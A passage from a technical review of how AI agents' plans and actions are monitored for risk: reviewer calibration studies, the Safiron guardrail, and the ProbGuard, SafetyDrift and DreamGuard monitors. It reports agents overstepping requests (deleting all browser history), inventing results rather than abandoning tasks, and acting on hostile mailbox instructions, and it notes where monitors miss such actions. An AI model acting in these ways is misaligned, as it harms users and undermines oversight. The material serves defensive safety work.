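The instruction to look for bugs lowered the average estimates by 12 to 15 points. It also reduced the expected calibration error, which is the average gap, across groups of similar estimates, between the success rate the reviewer predicted and the actual rate. The error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The more thorough review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

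The reviewer looking for bugs sometimes found a real fault. Another failed patch was supposed to make a library website return an extra book identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, because it noticed that a later function would drop the new field from the response.

When most attempts fail, any instruction that lowers a reviewer's estimates of success will improve its calibration, even if the reviewer finds no faults. Kaddour and colleagues therefore checked whether the estimates fell further for failed patches than for successful ones. For Gemini, they fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and for Claude by 16 and 8. A useful search for faults should produce this pattern, although neither difference was statistically significant. For GPT, the instruction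 lowered the estimates almost equally, by 12 and 11 points.

Simple recalibration reduced the calibration error of the ordinary GPT reviewer to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the GPT reviewer told to look for bugs. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that adjusts stated probabilities to match observed frequencies. If attempts rated at 73% succeed about 35% of the time, the curve turns 73% into roughly 35%. They do not mention testing the curve on new tasks, where the error may be higher than 0.01.

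Recalibration does not change the ranking, so the ordinary GPT reviewer's AUROC stays at 0.58. With a ranking this weak, most of the corrected estimates would have to lie fairly close to 35%, making them calibrated but of little use for judging any one task. A company also needs the outcomes of earlier tasks to fit the curve, whereas adding an instruction to a prompt requires no such data. Methods that train an estimator on past outcomes can use more information than the stated probability alone.

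The study measured task failure, not harm, which is one reason to be careful about applying its results to plans for high-stakes actions. A patch might fail its tests without doing any damage, or pass them and still expose customers' passwords.

Second, the reviewer looking for bugs read finished patches. It could follow a value through the code and see where it disappeared, but a plan to "read the mailbox and refund the valid claims" has nothing comparable to follow. The instruction seems more promising for a plan whose details are fixed, such as a complete list of payees and amounts. Kaddour and colleagues did not test it on plans, but it is easy enough to be worth trying.

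### Ranking tasks and measuring their risk

Newer models are still overconfident before they start a task. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested models on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to do jobs such as repairing a repository or setting up a service. They gave each model only the task description and asked it to estimate its chance of success. On a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with open weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Two much smaller models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the three models overestimated by 15, 24 and 41 points, in the same order.

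GLM-5.2 had a smaller gap than the coding models, but because it solved 72.8% of the first set, it could not have overestimated its success by more than about 27 points. Its Brier score of 0.21 was slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have got by predicting a 72.8% chance of success for every task. The smaller models scored 0.30 and 0.40, which were further behind the scores they would have got by predicting their own success rates for every task.

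A model can greatly overestimate its chance of completing a task. On one task, involving a server that checks access tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, close to its estimate, but Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. The estimates may have reflected how routine the task looked rather than what each model could do.

A more capable reviewer does help with finished work. Suvarna and colleagues had each model score 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at every task in the first set, then chose the highest-scoring one for each task. A random choice would have been correct 42.0% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's choices were correct 54.2% of the time and GLM-5.2's 64.6%, while a perfect reviewer would have reached 85.0%. But finished attempts come with error messages and test output, which a reviewer of a plan doesn't have.

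Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asked agents to state their confidence at every step. The agents were assessing themselves during a run, not reviewing a plan, but the results show the difference between ranking and calibration unusually clearly. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.1's last stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 on simulated online shopping. Its calibration error was 0.48, so the stated confidence was usually far from the true chance of success. Matsnev concludes that such confidence is useful for ranking cases but needs recalibrating before anyone reads it as a probability.

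Even the ranking failed on copies of eleven real websites, where the same model and prompt had an AUROC of 0.42, slightly worse than chance. A company that wants to have a person review the tenth of its plans with the lowest confidence scores should therefore first check the ranking on its own kind of work.

A high AUROC can also reflect differences in run length rather than good judgement. Matsnev took the geometric mean of the agent's confidence values across the steps of simulated household tasks, which gave an AUROC of 0.91 with the simple prompt. Replacing the agent's confidence with random numbers gave 0.92, and using only the number of steps gave 0.96. Failed runs were longer, and the combined score mostly measured length. Nobody knows how long a run will be before it starts, so an AUROC like this is weak evidence of how well a model can review a plan.

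Self-assessment may also take effort away from the task. Average success across Matsnev's five models and five sets of tasks fell from 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt to 27.0% with the most elaborate one. Matsnev attributes this small difference to a limited reasoning budget that has to cover both the task and the self-assessment. This is a modest reason for a company to use a separate reviewer.

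Models may do better when the question is narrower. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, asked GPT-5.5 whether a task could be done at all, rather than whether the agent would succeed. They made impossible or ambiguous versions of feasible tasks, for example by asking the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.89 on terminal tasks and 0.63 on simulated retail customer service, where the Brier score of 0.318 was worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Tuning the agent's prompts and surrounding software raised the retail AUROC to more than 0.8.

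The models and tasks differ from those in the coding study, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, "does every payee appear in the billing records?" is probably a better question for a reviewer than "how likely is this plan to succeed?", because the reviewer can look up the answer to the first.

### Safiron, a model trained to flag risky plans

Huang and colleagues trained a guardrail model, Safiron, that gives a verdict, which is easier to act on than a poorly calibrated percentage. Safiron checks for violations of safety policies, including those caused by the agent's own mistakes, so it comes closer to measuring harm than the studies of success do.

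Records of dangerous plans are scarce, so Huang and colleagues built a system called AuraGen to manufacture them. A language model receives a description of an environment, its tools and its constraints, and writes a user's request with a harmless plan for carrying it out. AuraGen then picks a type of risk and has a model work it into the plan in one of four ways. Applied to the refunds, these might look as follows:

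- **Change one action:** the agent sends one refund to the wrong account.
- **Replace several consecutive actions:** the agent looks up an outsider's account and adds it to the payment list.
- **Abandon the original goal partway through:** the agent reads the claims, then exports the customer file to an outside address.
- **Change the middle but keep the last action:** the agent raises some of the amounts, then releases the payments as planned.

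The last kind tests whether a reviewer examines the rest of a plan even when its ending seems correct. A planted risk can make the rest of a plan incoherent, so another model scores each example on five criteria, such as whether the later actions still make sense. AuraGen uses the scores to discard poor examples. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 training examples, with a median length of nine actions.

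Agents write their plans in different formats, so a component called the adapter converts them into a common one before Safiron reads them. Safiron is a fairly small model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Ministral. It first learned to imitate labelled examples, then went through reinforcement learning. In that second stage, it earned a full point for passing a harmless plan or for flagging a risky one under the right category, and half a point for flagging a risky plan under the wrong category. A miss or a false alarm earned nothing. Its explanations did not affect the score, because judging them during training would have taken too many resources.

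The mix of training examples mattered more than their number. Moving from three harmless plans per harmful one to four harmful plans per harmless one raised detection of harmful plans by 15 to 20 percentage points. Expanding the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 examples without changing the mix often added only two to five points.

To test Safiron, Huang and colleagues built Pre-Exec Bench, which contains 1,001 harmless plans and 671 risky ones. Eight language models wrote the plans and inserted the risks, often with one model altering another's plan. Three human experts checked each pair of harmless and risky plans, and a pair stayed in only if all three approved it.

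| Reviewer | Risky plans flagged | Harmless plans flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 97.3% | 7% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 95% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 92% | 43.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.3% | 49% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.2% | 31% | 65.2% |

The first column is recall, although Huang and colleagues call it "harmful detection precision". The false-alarm rates in the second column follow from the accuracy and the numbers of risky and safe plans. GPT-5 flagged almost every plan, so it caught nearly all the risky ones but raised so many false alarms that its accuracy was below the 59.9% a reviewer would score by passing everything.

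About 40% of the plans in the benchmark are risky, a far higher share than most companies would see. If ten plans in 1,000 were risky, and detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, Safiron would catch nearly all ten and raise about 66 false alarms, so roughly one flagged plan in eight would be risky. GPT-5 would raise about 945 false alarms, and the people reviewing them would soon stop reading them.

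Reinforcement learning made Safiron more likely to flag plans. Before that stage, it caught 93.9% of the risky plans and flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. Huang and colleagues chose the later version, which misses fewer than half as many risky plans but raises about twice as many false alarms. If ten in every 1,000 plans were risky, the later version would catch about one more risky plan per 3,000 reviewed and raise about 100 more false alarms. Those extra false alarms are worth accepting for large payments that nobody can reverse, but not for small purchases that the company can return.

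Safiron's lead over the general models probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere. Its training examples and the test plans contain risks planted in the same four ways, and the model that generated its training data was also one of those that wrote the test. The general models had no such preparation, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Requiring unanimous approval also removed many of the borderline plans that a reviewer would find hardest in practice.

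The benchmark was also not fully separate from training, although Huang and colleagues describe it as strictly held out. They trained one filter for AuraGen's examples on the experts' decisions about which benchmark plans to keep. This can't explain much of Safiron's lead, because in their comparison of filters, this one raised accuracy only from 93.9% without any filter to 95.1%.

Safiron's explanations are less reliable than its verdicts. It named the right category for 64.6% of the risky plans it caught, and 57.0% of its explanations were correct. If an employee checks the reason given for flagging the refund plan and finds nothing wrong, they might release the money even though the flag was justified. The employee should use the explanation as a starting point and keep checking the plan even if the stated reason is wrong.

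### From good verdicts to safer tasks

A reviewer can do well on a benchmark and still prevent little harm. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested both with agents that operate desktop software. In the first test, the reviewer saw the user's request, the current screen and one proposed action, and had to classify the action as allowed, unrelated to the request, or unsafe. Human annotators had labelled 324 such actions, 128 of them as unsafe.

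Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 79.9% of its labels correct. Its published scores imply that it labelled about 69% of the unsafe actions as unsafe. It mislabelled some of the rest as unrelated, but still blocked them. It allowed about 24 of the 244 actions that it should have blocked, and blocked about three of the 80 legitimate ones.

The results for DeAction, a tool for checking agents' actions, suggest how far a score can fall on a new benchmark. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it had a reported accuracy of 84% on the benchmark its developers introduced alongside it. On OSGuard, the same setup reached 58% accuracy and recognised only 21% of the unsafe actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an ordinary reviewing prompt recognised 48%. Safiron's score might fall less on unfamiliar plans, but its result on Pre-Exec Bench doesn't show that it would.

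Gemini's accuracy also depended on the source of the danger. It correctly labelled every action from ordinary task runs and 83.8% of the actions that a model had designed to be subtly unsafe. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% when Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan changed the environment so that a normal way of doing the task became harmful.

In the second test, an agent carried out 45 complete tasks in environments like these. One request was to clear the user's YouTube history. The browser also contained history from other sites, and the agent could satisfy the request by deleting everything. Every task had a safe solution, and the agent had already succeeded at the original versions.

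Without a reviewer, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. When Gemini, the best reviewer of single actions, checked each action and sent back objections, the agent again completed 28 safely but still completed 15 unsafely. Gemini turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. The test was small, so the drop of two unsafe runs could be luck.

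### What reading alone can catch

Judging risk by reading works best when the danger is visible in the request, the plan or the records available to the reviewer. A command that deletes a customer database looks dangerous to almost anyone. So does a payment to an account missing from the customer file, if the reviewer has that file. Commercial products that automatically review agents' actions rely on similar reading.

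A reviewer can also notice when a plan does more than the user asked. For example, the user might mention only YouTube when the plan clears the whole browser, or ask for refunds when the plan also changes customers' stored account details. To catch this, the reviewer needs the user's original request. If it sees only the agent's summary, an agent that misunderstood the request can pass that misunderstanding on to the reviewer.

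Missing confirmation is another fault that a reviewer can sometimes see in writing, such as when a plan releases money without asking anyone or a request leaves out something the agent needs to know. But agents are unreliable at spotting such gaps. Matsnev removed details from half the requests in two sets of tasks and told agents to ask for clarification when a request was incomplete. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked in 48% of the cases where it should have, and 94% of its questions were justified. On shopping tasks, the figures were 11% and 27%. A request for a shirt still makes sense without a colour, so the agent had little reason to suspect that the user had one in mind.

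A plan can also look right because the reviewer cannot see the fact that makes it wrong, such as an error in the customer file. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents carrying out tasks. The agents had the most trouble with obstacles that appeared only during the task. After being tuned for both caution and usefulness, the agent abandoned 44% of the terminal tasks with these hidden obstacles, compared with at least 65% of the tasks whose obstacles were visible earlier. No version of the agent responded correctly to any of eleven new retail tasks with hidden obstacles.

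Letting the reviewer look things up helps if it knows where to look. A world model can also help by revealing consequences not written in the plan.

A reviewer that sees only the plan, however capable, can't detect hostile content that the agent hasn't read yet. Suppose two mailboxes are identical except that one contains a hidden instruction to add a payee. Before the agent opens either mailbox, its plan is the same for both, so the reviewer can't tell them apart. It can warn that strangers can write to the mailbox, but it can't determine whether one of them has. This is another reason to review the plan after the agent has read the messages.

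Finally, the agent may not do what it wrote. In one run of the terminal tasks with obstacles, the agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 cases, but it went on to abandon the task for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 26. An approved plan may likewise be a poor guide to what the agent does later.

Software outside the agent can close part of this gap. When Chen and colleagues let the surrounding program record the decision to abandon a task, it did so correctly in 53 of the 64 cases. They didn't credit the agent for this because they were measuring its own behaviour, but a company trying to stop a bad payment has no reason to care whether the agent or the program stops it. For the refunds, the program could compare each payment with the approved list and refuse any that differed in payee or amount.

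## Risk estimates learned from earlier runs

A company that has run an agent many times can estimate the risk of a new run by counting past failures instead of asking a model how risky the run looks. If one of the last thirty refund runs paid the wrong account, the simplest estimate for the next run is one in thirty. But this estimate is the same for every run and doesn't change as a run proceeds. More useful methods also count the steps within each recorded run, so the estimate can change as the job moves from one state to another.

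### How ProbGuard turns records into a probability

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, that estimates during a run how likely the agent is to stay safe until the end. In one example, a household agent puts water on to boil and then leaves to fetch a parcel. Neither action is dangerous on its own, but the danger grows while the stove is unattended, so a monitor that reacts only once the time limit has passed reacts too late.

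An expert in the task first chooses predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the situation. In the kitchen example, they cover whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. Each moment in a recorded run becomes a set of answers, called an abstract state. The expert marks some states as unsafe and rules out impossible transitions between states, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision.

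A program then counts how often the recorded runs moved from each state to each other state. In the kitchen example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, a probability of 31/184, or 16.85%. Together, these probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

Some possible moves may never appear in the records, and a plain count would give them a probability of zero. ProbGuard avoids this by adding 1 to the count of every move that the expert considers possible. If the runs left state i a total of n_i times, n_ij of them for state j, and k_i moves are possible from i, the estimated probability is

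(n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i).

ProbGuard uses Laplace smoothing to estimate the chain's transition probabilities, and it counts staying in the same state as a transition. It then uses the finished chain to calculate the probability of never reaching an unsafe state, and raises an alert when that probability falls below a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter.

### A chain for the refund agent

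Two predicates are enough for a small version of the refund job: whether the payment list contains an account that is missing from the customer file, and whether the agent has released the payments. They give four states: a clean draft, a suspect draft, a clean release and a suspect release, which is the unsafe one. Here are invented counts from thirty runs, all of which start with a clean draft:

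| Move | Count | Smoothed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clean draft to clean draft | 62 | 63/100 |
| Clean draft to suspect draft | 6 | 7/100 |
| Clean draft to clean release | 29 | 30/100 |
| Suspect draft to suspect draft | 1 | 2/10 |
| Suspect draft to clean draft | 5 | 6/10 |
| Suspect draft to suspect release | 1 | 2/10 |

Let C be the probability of staying safe from a clean draft, and S the probability from a suspect draft. A clean release is safe for good and a suspect release is not, so

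C = 0.63C + 0.07S + 0.30

S = 0.60C + 0.20S.

The second equation gives S = 0.75C. Putting this into the first gives C = 0.945 and S = 0.709. The risk is therefore 5.5% at the start of a run and 29.1% once a suspect account is on the list.

The monitor raises an alert as soon as the suspect account appears if the threshold is 0.9, but only after the money has gone if it is 0.7. Smoothing also makes a large difference because there are so few records. Without it, the starting risk would be 3.3% (one bad run in thirty), and the risk from a suspect draft would be 19.4%.

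### What the sample-size guarantee covers

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate how many recorded runs a company needs to be 95% confident that the chain's estimate is within ten percentage points of the true probability. The driving tasks require between 185 and 1,016 runs without smoothing, and the household tasks require between 530 and about 100,000 with smoothing. Their experiments used only thirty runs per scenario or task, so the guarantee did not apply to the chains they tested. A margin of ten points is also wide for a refund agent whose estimated risk is 5.5%.

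Even with enough runs, the guarantee covers only the difference between the learned chain and the true chain over the same abstract states. If the predicates leave out something important, more runs will not reveal it. For example, if a thief has changed an account number in the customer file itself, the payment list will match the file, and the chain will represent the theft as a clean release.

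The chain also ignores how a run reached its current state. For example, the draft counts as clean after the agent removes a suspect account, even though a persistent forger may be about to write again. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a pipeline for checking whether this simplification is reasonable. The pipeline tests whether knowing the previous state improves predictions, compares predicted with recorded times to success, and gives intervals for the results. On seven sets of controlled runs, the chain's predicted success rates were within 5.3 percentage points of the rates in runs held back for testing. The paper leaves real software and customer-service runs for later work.

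The guarantee also no longer holds if the company changes the agent or gives it a new kind of task, because ProbGuard collects its records before deployment and does not update them during use.

### Warning times and lost work

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard in seven driving scenarios with Apollo, driving software that combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe runs and warned before every violation. Depending on the scenario, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 seconds, too short for a passenger to act, to 15.84 seconds. It was under a second in three of the seven scenarios.

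The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, where the false-alarm rate was 100%. At a threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rate was already 75%. A monitor that always raises an alarm will warn very early, so a warning time means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

The household tests ran an agent built on GPT-4o-mini in a simulator. When ProbGuard predicted danger, it either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt so that the agent could revise its next action.

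| Response to predicted danger | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the run | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warning the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the strictest stopping rule cut it by 93.60%. In every 100 runs, the warnings prevented about 27 unsafe runs, but the agent completed about 12 fewer tasks. Stopping at the same threshold prevented about 11 more unsafe runs but reduced completed tasks by another 37, or roughly three for each further unsafe run prevented. Losing three tasks is reasonable if it prevents a kitchen fire, but probably not if it only prevents a broken cup.

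These figures come from one weak model in one simulator. Dantas and colleagues cite the 65.37% in their review. They gave seven of their nine main claims about the field the lowest certainty rating because each was based on one or two studies in narrow domains.

### When the type of task does most of the predicting

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a similar monitor for office and technical work. They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on forty simulated tasks, for a total of 357 runs. Their chain has five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", based on the sensitivity of the data the agent has read, the power of its tools, and whether its actions can be undone.

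When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all the tasks, the "mild" level seemed more dangerous than "critical", with a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps compared with 29.5%. This happened because "mild" states were especially common in communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation, while "critical" states came from every type of task. When they fitted a separate chain for each type of task, higher levels meant higher risk.

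The monitor with separate chains caught 94.7% of violations in 72 test runs and had a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. But the type of task alone predicts violations almost as well:

| Type of task | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flagged every communication or data-handling task and nothing else would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The chain's reported accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it can tell a dangerous run from a safe run of the same type. It can still help with timing, since it warned 3.7 steps ahead on average.

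The labels may also exaggerate the danger. The classifier's labels are based on which tools the agent used, not what it wrote, so they don't reflect whether the agent removed private details before sending an email. Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation, but this follows from their chain having no state for finishing a job safely. In the refund chain, where a clean release ends the run, 94.5% of runs end safely.

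Dhodapkar and Pishori formally rejected the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. Adding the previous state raised the accuracy of next-state predictions from 75.3% to 81.6%, but the resulting monitor caught the same share of violations at the same false-alarm rate. The assumption was therefore harmless in this test, perhaps because the type of task already largely indicated whether a violation would occur.

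### Applying a chain to a plan

These monitors need the current state of a run as input. Before the refund agent starts, every run has a clean draft and gets the same risk estimate, 5.5%, however good or bad the plan is. To compare plans, a reviewer would have to predict the states each one would pass through.

For many actions, a reviewer can predict the next state from the written plan. Dhodapkar and Pishori used fixed rules to work out how 85% of steps changed the state and asked a language model about the rest. A reviewer could go through a plan line by line in the same way, noting, for example, that the agent would read customer records in step two and send an email in step five. When the next state depends on what the agent finds, the reviewer would need a simulation or a world model.

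The counts would also have to come from comparable plans. In the refund example, 60% of moves from a suspect draft lead back to a clean one because the agent is still editing the list. If an approver accepts the list and the agent carries it out exactly, the agent can no longer correct a mistake, so the 29.1% estimate is far too low. The company would need records of finished lists and what happened when it paid the refunds.

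Letting a program find the states makes the chain easier to build. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds one state for each kind of action in the records, plus a starting state, without expert predicates. Each of the study's twelve public datasets had between 6 and 42 kinds of action. The resulting models could flag a coding agent's failing runs before they ended. However, the models predict task failure, and a list of tool names cannot show whether a payment went to the right person.

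### DreamGuard's hazard scores

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also learns its own summary of a run. It uses a small language model to turn the user's request, the latest information from the environment and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size summary at each step, predicts what the summary would be if the action went ahead. This is a kind of world model, although it predicts numbers rather than a readable description of the result.

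DreamGuard calculates two scores from the prediction. The hazard score estimates whether the proposed action would cause harm immediately, and the prefix-risk score estimates whether the run so far is heading towards harm. To train the prefix-risk score, Lin and colleagues used a target of 1 for the harmful action and the action just before it, 0.51 for the action two steps before the harmful one, and 0.26 for the action three steps before. Earlier actions had a target of zero.

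DreamGuard blocks an action if its hazard score is above a threshold. Otherwise it combines the hazard score with recent averages of the prefix risk, and holds the action if the result is above a second threshold. It lets all other actions through. For the refund agent, DreamGuard might hold the action that adds a stranger's account to the list and block the one that releases the payment.

Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using only safe runs, which are plentiful. They recorded the highest score in each run and chose a threshold that only a preset share of the runs would exceed. This controls false alarms but not misses, and it works only if later safe runs resemble the ones used to set the thresholds.

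The results on other tasks show how much this condition matters. Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift's runs, then used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Main dangers | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | Risk that builds up over several steps | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection | 76.9% | 29.4% |
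| Agent Security Bench | Direct and indirect attacks | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | Leaks, stolen credentials, injection | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On familiar tasks, DreamGuard may have benefited from the close link between task type and violations in SafetyDrift. On AgentDojo, it flagged safe runs about eight times as often as it did on familiar tasks. A company using DreamGuard would at least have to reset the thresholds with its own safe runs.

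The run's history did help reduce false alarms, however. When Lin and colleagues removed the recurrent summary and scored each action using only the request, the current observation and the action itself, the share of safe runs wrongly flagged on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 73.7%, though this version caught every unsafe run.

In another test, with a live agent, GPT-5.1, on 100 cases with imitation tools, DreamGuard raised the number of unsafe cases handled safely from 9 to 35 of 48. The number of harmless cases completed usefully fell only from 49 to 47 of 52. This is a good tradeoff, although the agent still failed to handle 13 unsafe cases safely. With the best competing guardrail, it handled 32 unsafe cases safely, three fewer than with DreamGuard, and completed the same number of harmless ones.

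### Training an agent's confidence on real outcomes

Agents not trained to judge their own chances of success tend to be overconfident. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence with every action. Each step was labeled with the outcome of the whole attempt, so high confidence at any step counted as a mistake if the attempt later failed.

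In the basic version, the reward for a stated confidence is 1 minus its Brier score. If the agent states c and the true chance of success is p, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. An agent with a 20% chance of success earns 0.84 on average if it states 20%, but only 0.35 if it states 90%.

Hathidara trained the agent on simulated household tasks, with six attempts at each task in a batch, and compared four versions of the reward. The expected calibration error across all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always stated 6% would have had almost no calibration error.

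The ranking results are more informative because Hathidara separated three reasons why a confident step might belong to a successful attempt. The task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the number of steps taken so far may indicate the outcome. Looking only at the first three steps largely removes the effect of length, and comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty.

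| Comparison, first three steps | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| All steps, tasks mixed | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

The agent became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara had chosen in advance to use the comparison between attempts as the main test, and none of the four versions passed it. On a set of text games, training improved this comparison at the first step, but Hathidara could not separate the effect of the confidence reward from that of learning to state confidence in the right format.

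The confidence stated with the first action, before the agent has seen any results, is the most relevant to plan review. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. A company could use this confidence to decide which jobs to give the agent and which to give an employee. It would be less useful for choosing between two plans for the same refunds.

Training also made high confidence a more reliable sign of success. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that came from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. That is useful for sorting low-stakes tasks, but an agent that fails at least a third of the time when most confident should not release payments without review. The training also used task success, not harm, as its outcome.

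### Too few records of the actions that matter most

A weakness of learning from past runs is that companies have the fewest records of the actions they most need to judge. An agent may send thousands of emails for every large payment it makes, and almost none of the payments will go wrong. SafetyDrift reports two violations in 67 runs of its debugging tasks, which would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 10.4% if the runs were independent. The real uncertainty is greater because the runs were repetitions of only ten tasks.

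Smoothing doesn't supply the missing evidence. Suppose none of the thirty refund runs had paid a wrong account, because the agent had corrected the suspect draft all six times. Adding 1 to the count of each possible move gives a starting risk of 2.7%, while adding 0.1 gives 0.3%. The records are the same, so the estimates differ only because the person who built the chain chose a different number to add.

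An approval gate can bias the records. If approvers refuse most lists that contain a suspect account, the company rarely learns which of those lists would have led to a wrong payment. The few they approve are probably the ones that looked least suspicious. A chain fitted to these outcomes will underestimate the risk of suspect drafts, and someone may then use it to argue for relaxing the gate.

Failures are rare, so waiting for more of them takes too long. *SCARCE* (2026) starts from an older method, subset simulation, which divides a rare event into a series of more common ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities.

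A chain for the refund agent can do something similar. To show that the risk is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean runs of the whole job, by the 3/n rule. It could instead show that a suspect account gets onto the list in fewer than 1% of runs, and that the agent releases fewer than 1% of the lists that contain one. Each claim takes about 300 clean runs. For the second, the company can start the agent in a sandbox with a suspect account already on the list, so it doesn't have to wait for one to appear. The total is then about 600 runs instead of 30,000, at slightly lower confidence.

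This works only if the tests start from realistic suspect drafts. The agent can easily notice a clumsily planted account, but a forged email good enough to get an account onto the list may also be good enough to keep it there. If the agent releases half of such lists, the risk is up to one in 200, not one in 10,000. Realistic cases are rare, so they are hard to find as well as to count. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* notes that some estimation methods need examples of the rare event to start, and that obtaining them can itself be a rare-event problem.

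Another option is to extrapolate from test queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work that measures how likely each of many test queries is to produce a bad answer. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast that probability for the worst query among a much larger number. But according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the forecast requires knowing what inputs people will send after deployment. A company may know that for ordinary customers, but not for thieves who write new messages once the old ones stop working.

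The objection is therefore mostly right about harm itself but weaker about the steps that lead to it. A company can learn from a few hundred ordinary runs how often suspect accounts reach the payment list and how often the agent removes them. To estimate the chance that a well-made forgery ends in a payment, it needs tests designed to produce such a payment.

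## Simulating what a plan would do

Records of past runs can tell a company how often its agent goes wrong, but not what today's refund list would do to today's accounts. To find that out, a reviewer can try the plan somewhere its actions have no real effects. There are three common ways to do this, and they differ mainly in where the results of the agent's actions come from:

| Method | Source of each result | Main cost | How it could mislead a reviewer of the refunds |
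|---|---|---|---|
| A language model plays the tools | The model writes the reply a tool might give | Model calls, but no software to build | It invents a reply confirming that a stranger's account belongs to a customer |
| A world model predicts consequences | The model describes the state an action would lead to | Extra model calls for every action | It overlooks that two customers share a name |
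| A sandbox runs the plan on a copy | Real software acts on copied data | Building the copy and restoring it before each trial | The imitation bank accepts a payment that the real bank would reject |

### Invented replies, predictions and copies

Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate an agent's tools, in the 2023 paper *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. The model receives the agent's tool call and writes a plausible reply, so researchers can test agents on tools that nobody has built. The agents of 2023 are long out of date, and the study now matters mainly as the origin of this method, but researchers still use its 144 test cases.

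Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, ran these cases using GPT-4o both to simulate the tools and to judge whether each run was safe. Two members of the team checked the safety verdicts by hand and agreed with 97.9% of them, but high agreement is easier to reach when nearly all the runs are safe. If the labels were "safe" and "unsafe", the published agreement statistics imply that the human checkers and GPT-4o agreed on only three unsafe runs and disagreed on three others. The tools' replies were also made up by a model. Agreement that an agent had emailed the wrong person would therefore not show whether a real address book would have offered that person's name.

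Invented replies are most useful for producing large numbers of dangerous situations with little effort. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used them to generate training data for a guardrail. One model played the agent, another played the tools, and a third rejected runs that were incomplete or inconsistent with the task. This produced 75,180 examples, each a partly finished run with a safety label from GPT-5.5. Invented replies are a poor choice for reviewing a real plan when the outcome depends on facts the model doesn't have, such as who owns a bank account.

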